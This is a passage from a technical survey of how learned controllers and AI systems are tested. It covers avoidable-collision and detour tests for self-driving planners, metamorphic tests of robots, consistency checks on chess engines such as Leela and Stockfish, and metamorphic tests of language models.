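Once a developer has used a test state to repair, train or select a policy, the policy's success on that state is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Different starting states from the same fuzzer are a better check, but a policy can improve on one fuzzer's tests and get worse on those from other fuzzers, as Kang and colleagues' walking policy did after retraining.

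A developer should therefore set aside some test states before the repair starts, including some from a method the repair doesn't use. Slightly shifted copies of the repaired states don't count as new. The final tests should also measure reward or goal-reaching, since the repaired two-way truck would pass a test that measured only safety. If the developer uses the results for another repair, they will need new states for the next check.

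The number of new tests limits how low a failure rate they can rule out. If a policy fails none of 1,000 independent random tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a policy with that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. With 10,000 tests, the true failure rate could still be about 0.03%.

In a driving task called Car2D, Kresse and colleagues' original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but their verifier found a possible failure after three steps. The tool changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The failure may have been real but rare. It may also have been a false alarm, because the sets of states the verifier checks can include states the controller never reaches.

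## What have these methods found in self-driving cars and robots?

In a modular self-driving system, such as Baidu's Apollo or the open-source Autoware, a perception module detects what is around the car, a prediction module estimates how everything will move, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes. An end-to-end system uses neural networks that go more or less directly from sensor data to driving commands. Testers can check a single output, such as one steering angle, or judge a whole drive. Checking a single output takes few resources, but a wrong one may never put the car in danger.

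### The same road in different weather

Early metamorphic tests of driving networks worked on single camera images. *DeepTest* (2017) tested networks that predict a steering angle from an image. If the tester adds fog or blurs the picture, the road still bends the same way, so the angle should stay about the same. *DeepRoad* (2018) writes such relations in a general form:

$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)),$$

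where $p$ is the network, $i$ is the image, $f_I$ is the change to the image and $f_O$ is the change this should cause in the output. For fog, $f_O$ leaves the angle alone. If the tester mirrored the image, $f_O$ would reverse the angle's sign. According to Mazouni and colleagues, DeepRoad produces better rain and snow scenes than DeepTest, but the tester first has to train a separate network to generate them.

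Taken literally, the equation would flag a difference of a hundredth of a degree. A road rarely has one correct steering angle, so a very tight relation produces many false alarms and a very loose one misses many bugs. DeepTest sets its tolerance in proportion to the network's usual error:

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\, MSE_{orig}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the correct angle on record for image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the changed image, $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses $\lambda$.

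If the mean squared error is 4 square degrees and $\lambda$ is 4, the right-hand side is 16, so the network passes if its angle in fog is within 4 degrees of the recorded one. A worse network, with a mean squared error of 16, may be off by 8 degrees and still pass. The same mistake can therefore count as a bug in a more accurate network but not in a less accurate one. The rule also requires a recorded angle for every image, so it only partly avoids the oracle problem.

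Even a clear violation isn't a bug in the sense used for policies, because nobody has tested what happens when the car keeps driving. The network predicts a new steering angle many times a second, so the next prediction may correct the mistake before the car has moved far. But an error within the tolerance could take the car off the road if the network repeated it in every frame.

### Traffic rules as relations

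Other relations require the output to change in a particular way. For example, a relation might require a car to slow down by 25% in rain, so a car that drives at 40 km/h in dry weather would have to drive at 30 km/h in rain. Driving at 32 km/h would violate the relation, although that speed may be safe. The test result therefore depends on the 25% figure, which somebody chose by judging how a good driver behaves.

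In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) take their relations from traffic law. They collected 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California, and had language models rewrite each in a fixed form. For example, given a car approaching an intersection, when the tester adds a red light, then the car should slow down. This relation doesn't have to specify a percentage by which the speed should drop, because any lower speed satisfies it.

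A relation applies only to suitable scenes, so a rule about school zones is useless for a recording from a motorway. In AutoMT, a model that interprets images describes each recording, and the system then picks a rule that fits. An image editor adds details such as a red light or rain, and a video generator turns the edited picture into a short clip. The recordings were 217 one-second clips from Germany and 167 from California. AutoMT found up to 20.55% more violations than the methods Liang and colleagues compared it with, one of which used nine relations that experts wrote by hand.

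Passing such a test is weak evidence of safe driving, since a car that slows from 50 km/h to 49 satisfies the relation and still runs the light. A failure can also be misleading if the edited light looks odd enough to confuse the network. Liang and colleagues accept that the clips may not match reality perfectly, but argue that failing to slow down for an added pedestrian or traffic sign is still a safety concern.

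### Collisions that another configuration would have avoided

When a test judges a whole drive, the problem of unavoidable crashes arises again. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) dealt with it by changing the settings of the planner they were testing, which came from an industrial partner. They count a collision as avoidable if the planner can get through the same scenario without a collision under some other configuration, in effect using the reconfigured planner as a rival policy.

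The planner lists possible paths, calculates a weighted sum of penalties for each, for things like danger and harsh acceleration, and drives the path with the lowest total. Suppose one path passes close to a parked car, with penalties of 3 for danger and 1 for discomfort. On another, the car brakes hard, with penalties of 1 and 4. If both weights are 1, the totals are 4 and 5, so the car passes close to the parked car. If the weight on danger is raised to 2, the totals are 7 and 6, so the car brakes instead.

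The usual industrial practice was to find a collision first and then look for planner weights that avoid it. This sometimes found no avoidable collisions, because the search favoured crashes so severe that no weights could prevent them. In *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* (2020), Calò and colleagues therefore searched for the scenario and the alternative weights together. Their search tries to make the scenario much more dangerous for the original planner than for the altered one, while changing the weights as little as possible. It found more avoidable collisions than the two-step approach.

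New weights that prevent one crash may not prevent others, so the group later searched for weights that prevent several collisions at once. The definition also misses some avoidable crashes. For example, if the perception module fails to detect a cyclist, there may be no weights that prevent the collision, even though a better system would have avoided it.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, added a second check to cover such cases. They tested a simple rule-based planner at a simulated intersection with two other cars. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds and tried up to 100 other settings for the planner. If none avoided the collision, they gave control of the car to a separate safety policy, which considers 30 random actions at each step and takes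 the one with the lowest predicted risk of a crash.

The other cars also used learned policies and could react to changes in the tested car's behavior. These policies behaved alike in half of the experiments and varied widely in the other half. Each row of the table covers 15,000 tests.

| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Other settings avoid it | Only the safety policy avoids it | Neither avoids it |
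|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the road | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across the road | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

If a tester had reported every collision as a bug, 10% to 48% of the reports would have lacked proof that the tested car could have done better. In some of these crashes, another car had left its course and driven straight at the tested car.

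In one of the avoidable crashes, the car in front stopped suddenly in a turn, and the tested car braked, then accelerated again and hit it. The planner only checks for vehicles inside a fan-shaped area, which had become too narrow to include the stopped car. A wider area would probably have prevented this collision, but it could also change how the car drives in other situations.

The last column of the table may also include real bugs, because a crash can be unavoidable two seconds beforehand even though the car could have prevented it by slowing down earlier. The cars in these tests drove at no more than 2 metres per second, about 7 km/h, and could stop from that speed in two seconds. At ordinary road speeds, a car can do much less to avoid a crash in two seconds.

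*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety* applies the same two-second limit to an ideal vehicle. Its method makes other road users close in on the tested car for a fixed time, and produces about 240 scenarios an hour with up to 80 accidents. The ideal vehicle could have avoided more than 90% of the accidents.

### A careful driver as the standard

Testers can also decide which collisions count by using a fixed model of a good driver, which doesn't depend on the system being tested. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, use one from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The car then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7.6 m/s². At 40 km/h, it travels almost 13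 metres before braking begins.

They applied the model to cases where an oncoming car makes a U-turn or swerves around an obstacle. If the model driver stops in time, the collision is avoidable. For example, when the tested car drives at 20 km/h and the oncoming car makes its U-turn at 10 km/h, the model driver avoids a collision if the turn begins 16 metres away, but not if it begins 15 metres away.

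Tran and colleagues then chose scenarios just on the avoidable side of this boundary and ran each one three times. They tested Autoware in the AWSIM-Labs simulator at 14 to 40 km/h, and six end-to-end driving systems in the CARLA simulator at 14 km/h. They also tested a version of Autoware with a safety shield that brakes hard when the estimated time to a collision falls below two seconds. The table gives totals across all speeds.

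| System | Collisions in U-turn tests | Collisions in swerve tests |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 9 of 72 | 44 of 72 |
| Autoware with shield | 0 of 30 | 3 of 72 |
| LAV | 6 of 12 | 0 of 18 |
| TransFuser | 1 of 12 | 18 of 18 |
| InterFuser | 6 of 12 | 17 of 18 |
| Latent TransFuser, Late Fusion and Geometric Fusion (each) | 6 of 12 | 18 of 18 |

Of the 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision. Every scenario was deliberately close to the limit, so this isn't a crash rate for ordinary traffic. The results also vary too much between manoeuvres to rank the systems. For example, LAV avoided every swerving car, but hit the turning car in every U-turn test where it drove one lane further out.

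A model driver that always notices danger at the right moment could set an unfair standard. Tran and colleagues therefore looked for collision-free runs and found at least one for every scenario in each simulator, so no scenario was impossible for a system that has to rely on simulated sensors.

Autoware's recordings suggest that it collided because it wrongly predicted where other cars would go. In one U-turn test, it predicted 1.7 seconds before impact that the oncoming car would drive diagonally across several lanes and leave the road. It only recognised the U-turn a second later. The shield prevented most of these collisions, including all nine in the U-turn tests. But the experiment measured only collisions and near misses in dangerous scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the shield would brake unnecessarily in normal traffic.

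A collision was avoidable if the model driver could have prevented it. But the model driver only brakes, so a collision it couldn't have prevented may still have been avoidable by steering.

Some testers use a quicker check that needs no model driver. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the last two seconds before a collision and counts it as avoidable if, at any moment, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The distance needed to stop from speed $v$ is

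$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5,$$

in metres, for a car that brakes at 6.5 m/s² and keeps a margin of 1.5 metres. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), this comes to 9.2 metres.

The check can be wrong if the danger appears late. Suppose a van pulls out of a side road one second before the collision. A second earlier the road was clear for more than 9.2 metres, so the check counts the collision as avoidable, although the car had no reason to brake then. *Teach-to-Crash* calls its result only "weak evidence" of a weakness that engineers could correct. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) guards against this error by counting a collision as avoidable only if the car's sensors had detected the other object for long enough beforehand.

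Waymo also tests its vehicles in situations where another road user causes a conflict and the car has to take urgent evasive action. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe these tests in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*.

### Detours that nothing required

A car can also drive badly without hitting anything. In *Decictor*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for unnecessary detours by Apollo 7.0. They started with a scenario in which people had confirmed that the car took the best route. They then added traffic cones or other vehicles without blocking that route, and checked whether the car still took it.

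Suppose the best route takes 60 seconds, and a few cones placed beside the lane leave it open and just as fast. If the car then takes a different route that needs 75 seconds, it is at least 15 seconds slower than the best route. This is not a relaxation, because the cones don't make the task easier. The comparison works because the tester already has a good plan and knows that the cones don't affect it.

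Decictor keeps the original route open by calculating which parts of the road the tested car will occupy during each two-second interval and keeping the added vehicles and cones out of them. When Cheng and colleagues drove the original route again in the changed scenarios, it was still possible in 97.9% of them.

Decictor doesn't compare travel times, though. It divides the map into squares of 2 metres and compares the squares that the two routes cover:

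$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{squares on both routes}}{\text{squares on either route}}.$$

Decictor reports a detour if the overlap is 0.6 or less. If each route covers 50 squares and they share 40, the overlap is 40/60 = 0.67, and the car passes. If they share only 35, the overlap is 35/65 = 0.54, which counts as a detour.

Cheng and colleagues used six starting scenarios, such as a left turn and a U-turn, and ran every method for four hours on each. They repeated this ten times. The co-authors judged every report, and a detour counted as confirmed only if all of them agreed that the new route was worse. The table gives average totals for the six scenarios. BehAVExplor reported the most detours of the seven tools in the comparison that are designed to find safety problems.

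| Method | Reported detours | Confirmed detours | Changes that left the route open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 16.7 | 9.5 | 70.8 |
| BehAVExplor | 17.2 | 8.4 | 32.0 |
| Random changes away from the route | 35.4 | 20.9 | 97.1 |
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 | 97.9 |

Keeping the changes away from the route roughly doubled the number of confirmed detours, and Decictor's guided search nearly doubled it again. But the co-authors confirmed only 61% of Decictor's reports. They confirmed all the reports for driving along a lane, but only 1.1 out of 5.8 in another scenario. Some of the rejected routes may have been just as good as the original, since the overlap doesn't measure how good a route is.

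The few changes that blocked the original route could account for up to a third of the 63.9 reports, although the co-authors would presumably have rejected those reports. A test took about 78 seconds, so the six four-hour sessions had room for about 1,100 tests. If 2.1% of the changes blocked the route, the car had a good reason to drive elsewhere in about 23 tests.

A tester could settle most of these doubts without a panel of judges by driving the original route in the changed scenario, which Decictor's simulator can already do. If that route is still open and is faster than the car's new one, the report is correct about travel time.

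Cheng and colleagues sorted the detours by cause and found that the most common causes were overestimating the effect of an obstacle (29%) and misjudging the free space between obstacles (28%). In one case, two cones stood near the exit of a junction without blocking it. The car was 2.1 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, but Apollo treated the lane as impassable and took the one beside it.

Whether this is a bug depends on the testing objective. Cheng and colleagues treat a gap of more than half a metre between the car and an obstacle as safe, but an engineer who wants a full metre might prefer the detour.

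### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the apple". Benchmarks usually judge these models by the final state, for example whether the robot has lifted the apple. Each task needs its own rule, and the rule ignores how the robot moved, so a robot that knocks over a glass on the way to the apple still passes.

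Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, compare the paths of the robot's hand in two related tests. They used five relations:

- If the instruction uses a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick", the path should stay about the same.
- If there is an additional object that isn't in the way, the path should stay about the same.
- If the light becomes slightly brighter or darker, the path should stay about the same.
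- If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the path should change clearly.
- If the apple is in a different place, the path should change roughly in proportion to the distance between the two places.

They use the Fréchet distance to compare two paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. Both can change speed or stop, but neither can go backwards. Two paths that follow the same route at different speeds therefore have a distance of zero.

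Valle and colleagues tested five models on two simulated robots and four tasks, such as putting one object on top of another. They created 9,320 related tests, five from each of 1,864 tests in which the robot had completed its task. They also ran the usual final-state check on each related test. The table shows how many tests failed each kind of check at three tolerances.

| Tolerance | Failed only the final-state check | Violated only the relation | Both | Tests that violated the relation (%) |
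|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 77 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 48 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 25 |

The final-state check found 4,295 failures, or 46% of the related tests, regardless of the tolerance, but the number of violations found only by the relations fell by three quarters from the tightest tolerance to the loosest.

These violation rates are a poor measure of the models' quality because Valle and colleagues chose the tolerances from the measured distances. About 20% of the distances were below 0.1 metres, half were below 0.2 and 80% were below 0.3. If all five relations had required the path to stay the same, these tolerances would automatically have produced violation rates of about 80%, 50% and 20%, and the actual rates are close to these. Tolerances chosen this way would have produced similar rates for a group of much better or much worse models.

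Valle and colleagues note that randomness alone can make two of the robot's paths differ. A tolerance would mean more if it reflected this variation. A tester could run each original test several times, measure the usual distance between the paths, and count only larger differences as violations.

The extra object caused the most violations in most combinations of model and task. But it was only 0.1 metres from the target, so it could have been reasonable for a robot hand to approach from another side. At the strictest tolerance, a detour of slightly more than 0.1 metres would count as a violation even if it prevented a collision with the object.

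Some of the failures in the final-state check are stronger evidence than any of the path violations. A synonym or a change of light doesn't change what the robot physically has to do. The robot completed the original test, so the same movements would complete the new one, at least in a simulator that repeats its physics exactly, and a failure on the new test was therefore avoidable. The final-state check needs no tolerance and only has to recognise success.

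The relations are more useful for finding problems that the final-state check can't detect. Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half from each kind of check, and described what went wrong. Failures found only by the final-state check were mostly incomplete tasks and actions in the wrong order. The relations more often exposed roundabout paths, shaky movements and collisions. Valle and colleagues call violations "potential faults", which is appropriate because the experts explained the failures but didn't estimate how many were false alarms.

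### From the simulator to the road

Calò, Nishiyama, Tran, Cheng and their respective colleagues ran their whole-drive tests in simulators, as was done in the robot tests. Tests in a simulator can miss some faults entirely. In the Decictor tests, Apollo received perfect information about its surroundings, so the tests couldn't have shown whether its cameras would miss a pedestrian. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, simulated a camera and three laser scanners for Autoware, and found that Autoware misjudged the size of the oncoming car until the last second or two.

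Simulators also make mistakes. *ICSFuzz* (2024) reports that the collision detectors in driving simulators can miss some collisions, so a car can pass a test despite hitting something. Repeating a test can also change its result. Autoware's results differed across three runs in 6 of its 48 scenarios. In several runs counted as collision-free, the estimated time to a collision fell as low as 0.01 or 0.02 seconds, so a slight error in the simulated brakes would have changed the result.

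The behaviour of other drivers affects whether a collision counts as avoidable. In the tests by Tran and colleagues, the oncoming car follows a fixed course and never brakes, whereas a real driver might brake and prevent the collision. In the Decictor tests, the added vehicles also keep to their planned courses, so the original route stays open when the tested car drives it again. On a real road, one of those vehicles might speed up and close the gap.

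Nishiyama and colleagues let the other cars react, which is more realistic but makes the result depend on how those cars learned to drive. If they tend to give way, a risky manoeuvre will look like a safe way to avoid the crash. A tester could repeat the avoidability check with several kinds of driver and trust the result more if the tested car avoids the crash with all of them.

It is also unclear how many of these findings the developers would accept as bugs. Cheng and colleagues relied on their own co-authors, one of whom had worked in industry, and Tran and colleagues inferred the likely causes from recordings. Neither group mentions an Apollo or Autoware developer confirming or fixing a reported bug. Confirmation matters more for detours than for collisions that a careful driver would have avoided. Such collisions are hard to defend, but Apollo's developers may have decided that the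 car should stay well away from cones.

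## How can a game-playing system be tested when it is stronger than its testers?

People can usually recognise an avoidable collision or a pointless detour, but nobody plays chess well enough to correct the best chess programs, known as engines. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) puts the engine Stockfish 17, at a moderate search depth, at about 3,000 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, was rated 2,839.

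In chess, the correct answer is known only when few pieces are left. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes endgame tablebases, which store the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. A game starts with 32 pieces, and the tablebases for seven took up more than a hundred terabytes.

Testers can measure an engine's overall strength by having it play games, but the results don't show which of its decisions were wrong. They do have rules about how positions compare, and in chess some of these rules are exact.

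### Four relations

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Leela scores each position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win), with 0 for a draw.

Let $V^{*}(s)$ be the result of perfect play by both sides from position $s$, seen by the player to move. The opponent moves next, so

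$$V^{*}(s)=\max_a\,\left[-V^{*}(s_a)\right],$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The researchers checked four relations:

- Position mirroring: if the tester gives White the position that Black had and Black the position that White had, and also switches whose turn it is, the value stays the same.
- Board transformations: if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
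- Forced moves: if only one move is legal, the maximum has only one term, so the value before the move is the exact negative of the value after it.
- Recommended moves: the same holds after the engine's preferred move, provided that it really is the best one.

A chess position in which castling is still possible is not exactly equivalent to its left-right reflection. Castling is a special move that requires the king and a rook to be on their starting squares, and Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that the reflection puts the king on a different file, where it can't castle. Of the 500 reflected pairs they used to test language models, 349 included a position in which castling was still possible, so they used Stockfish to check that the two positions in each pair were at least roughly equal.

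### How often Leela contradicted itself

For three of the relations, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the board transformations they generated 200,000 at random, each with four pieces per side. Leela examined 400 positions, or search nodes, for each evaluation. For pairs of evaluations that should have agreed, the table gives the percentage that differed by more than a given amount.

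| Relation | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Recommended moves | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Forced moves | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Position mirroring | 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0 |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.5 means that Leela's estimated chance of winning changed by 25 percentage points. This happened after about 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves. The rate for board transformations is higher partly because the researchers compared several versions of each board and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail. Those positions also differ from the games it learned from.

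More search reduced the failures but didn't remove them. The next table shows the percentages for recommended moves.

| Search nodes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 31.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 1,600 | 10.5 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| 3,200 | 6.5 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |

Eight times as much search, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

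As with the fuzzers, random sampling made the system look more reliable than it was. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards where Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. With 1,600 nodes per evaluation, random search found differences above 0.75 on 0.01% of boards, while the genetic algorithm found them on 0.08% to 0.2%. One run of the genetic algorithm also found a difference above 1, which random search never did.

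A chess player commenting on the researchers' blog post objected that Leela might not be superhuman with so little search. On the player's computer, Leela found the winning move in both positions of one mirrored pair after a few seconds and about 12,000 nodes. One of the researchers replied that an outside estimate put a 2021 version at roughly 3,000 Elo with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000. The player then accepted that the tested versions were almost certainly superhuman. The objection still matters somewhat to anyone who runs Leela for longer, because the longer search removed that contradiction.

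### Equal strength, unequal consistency

Fluri and colleagues repeated the tests on two forms of Stockfish 15.1, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses a hand-written formula. They adjusted the amount of search until each form scored about half the points against Leela. The neural version needed 81,000 nodes and the hand-written one about 4.1 million.

The two Stockfish versions were about equally strong, but evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of mirrored pairs for the neural version and 0.2% for the hand-written one. When the researchers limited the hand-written version's search to 81,000 nodes, its rate rose to 1.0%, so its extra search probably explains most of the difference. A tester therefore can't rank engines by strength from how often their evaluations of mirrored positions differ. The Stockfish rates also can't be compared directly with Leela's,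 because Stockfish reports a certain win when a win is only very likely, which enlarges the differences.

All these figures describe engines from 2023 or earlier, and Stockfish has since dropped its hand-written formula. But Hu and colleagues still had to allow for inconsistent evaluations from Stockfish 16.1 at a shallow search depth. They discarded pairs of rotated or reflected positions if Stockfish's evaluations of the two differed by more than 0.8 of a pawn.

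### The dispute over Stockfish

Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) tested Stockfish 15 in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. Their relations included mirroring, reflections, and replacing a rook or bishop with a queen. The queen can make every move the weaker piece could, so the position should be at least as good. According to Hu and colleagues, they used more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation.

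That last relation resembles a relaxation, but it has exceptions. A queen attacks more squares than a rook, so it can leave the opponent with no legal move while not in check. This is stalemate, which counts as a draw, so a win with a rook can become a draw with a queen. In practice the relation produced very few violations.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reran the experiment. Stockfish measures advantages in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the test allows small differences. After adjusting for the change of sides, two evaluations $x$ and $y$ violate a relation only if

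$$\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|}>\delta \quad\text{and}\quad |x-y|>\varepsilon.$$

With $\delta = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 25$, evaluations of 50 and 150 count as a violation, because 50 means a slight advantage and 150 means a comfortable one. Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 do not, because both mean the game is practically won.

The original results held up at the original search depth, where mirroring produced violations in 30.9% of cases with a strict pair of thresholds and 10.5% with a loose pair. But that depth was only 10, or five moves by each side. Martin and colleagues interviewed four strong players, two of them grandmasters, who all considered this too shallow for any purpose. Some wanted a depth of 25 or 30 for serious analysis.

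The replication's results are often more favourable to Stockfish, but searching deeper doesn't fully explain the difference. On the original positions, many of which were random boards or checkmate puzzles, searching to depth 15 or 20 raised the mirroring violations by 6.9% on average. Depth helped when the positions came from real games. On 21,000 positions from the website Lichess, searched to depth 20, violations of the left-right reflection averaged 3.4%, and almost none were above 30 centipawns.

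Martin and colleagues also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each. In every case they found a depth after which the violations stopped, but violations can disappear for several depths and then return. In a position from one of Carlsen's games, the mirrored evaluations agreed at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns in the original position and Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns in the mirror image. The evaluations agreed again at depth 21, and consistently from depth 25 to 30, the last depth plotted.

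### A bug or a feature?

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Stockfish can't examine every continuation, so it skips some based on what it has found so far. When the tester flips the board, Stockfish lists the legal moves in a different order, skips different continuations and may reach a different evaluation.

To test this explanation, they changed the program so that it considered corresponding moves in the same order in both positions. At depth 10, this eliminated 95.4% of the mirroring differences on random positions and 64.5% on Lichess positions. They conclude that the behaviour is "a feature, not a bug". Making the order independent of the board's orientation would slow the engine without improving its play.

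The explanation is convincing at depth 10, but at depth 20 the same change completely removed only 10% of the differences on random positions and 5% on Lichess positions. Martin and colleagues raise this to about half by also counting cases where the remaining difference is below 0.4 pawns, but one of the players they interviewed said that an advantage of 0.3 can matter in a quiet position. In 0.4% of the Lichess positions, Stockfish found a checkmate on one board and missed it on the other. Using the same move order brought the evaluations close together in about 60% of those cases.

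Even when the cause of a contradiction is known, at least one of the two evaluations was still wrong at that depth. Using the same move order on both boards could hide the error by making the evaluations equally wrong. Whether such an error matters depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants Stockfish to win games can ignore a shallow error that the search soon corrects, but a player studying an opening with fixed-depth analysis may get bad advice. Martin and colleagues found one short online discussion of the reported failures and no resulting change to Stockfish.

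### A wrong evaluation and a wrong move

Suppose Leela gives a position an evaluation of 0.6 and its mirror image −0.2. If $E$ is the engine's evaluation and $v$ is the correct value of both positions, then

$$|E(s)-v|+|E(s')-v|\ge|E(s)-E(s')|=0.8,$$

so at least one evaluation is off by 0.4 or more. The tester can't tell which one that is, and both may be wrong.

The contradiction also doesn't prove that the engine would choose a bad move. Suppose it rates three moves at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on one board, and the corresponding moves at −0.2, −0.4 and −0.7 on the other. Every rating is 0.8 lower on the second board, but the first move is still rated highest. This is even clearer with forced moves, since Leela's evaluation sometimes changed sharply after a player made the only legal move.

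Comparing the chosen moves directly wouldn't solve the problem. Fluri and colleagues note in their blog post that two very different evaluations can lead to the same move, and that a tiny change can switch an engine between two equally good moves.

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero to play noughts and crosses, a game in which the correct answers are known. AlphaZero is the learning method on which Leela's design is based. It soon played optimally against a perfect opponent. But when they checked its network on every legal position, the network sometimes predicted a loss in a won position, even while giving the winning move the highest probability. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

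Testing a network alone can expose a fault that the complete engine doesn't have. In a chess position in *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela's network gives a poor move the highest initial probability, 50.4%, although its evaluations favour the right move. The search corrects this after a few nodes.

Contradictory evaluations can be useful for training. For each position in a training game, Grupen and colleagues also trained the network on the symmetric version whose evaluation differed most from the original's. They didn't need to know which evaluation was wrong, because the result of the game served as the target for both. Combined with a change to how the program selects moves, this cut the average evaluation error by up to 55%.

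Of the four relations, only the recommended-move check provides much evidence about the engine's choices. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, then lowered the estimate to 0% after Black played it. The move gave White an opportunity for checkmate, and Fluri and colleagues call it a blunder. To prove that it was a bug by the definition used for policies, a tester would also have to show that another move was better. If every move lost, the rook move did no harm and the error was in the 68% estimate.

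Lost games can prove that a system stronger than its testers made a bad decision. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a rival policy against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The rival won by steering KataGo into positions it handled badly, although amateurs could easily counter the same moves. KataGo could therefore have done better against the rival, so it must have made at least one bad decision in each game it lost.

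A tester could look for similar proof in chess by having the engine play on from two mirrored positions. The opponent would have to be a deterministic program that gives mirrored replies on the two boards. If the engine won from one position and lost from the other, mirroring its winning moves would have won the lost game, so the position it lost from would be a bug against that opponent. If it won both, its contradictory evaluations of the positions would not have made it lose either game.

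## What do metamorphic tests reveal about language models' answers?

A tester who writes new questions for a language model usually has no answer key. As with the chess engines, the tester can ask two related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, 70 of which use it to test the models. Four kinds of relation are common.

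| Relation | Original question | Changed question | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Who is the author of *Hamlet*? | Same |
| Irrelevant text | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | The shop closes at six. Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Same |
| Negation | What is the capital of Spain? | What is not the capital of Spain? | Different |
| Logical equivalence | All birds can fly. Tweety is a bird. Can Tweety fly? | Anything that can't fly is not a bird. Tweety is a bird. Can Tweety fly? | Same |

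*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that automates such tests. In one example, the tool gave GPT-4o a sentence defining a cirque as the area where a glacier forms, and a question about which geological features glaciers form. The prompt included instructions to use only this information and to write "unknown" if the model couldn't answer. The model answered "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" when the tool added random spaces to the input.

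Extra spaces don't change the question, so at least one answer is wrong. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the sentence doesn't include that fact, so "unknown" is the right answer under the instructions.

### Comparing two answers

If the model has to choose from a fixed list, a program only needs to check whether two answers are identical. Free text is harder to compare, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. LLMORPH uses a small neural network that turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists $u$ and $v$:

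$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

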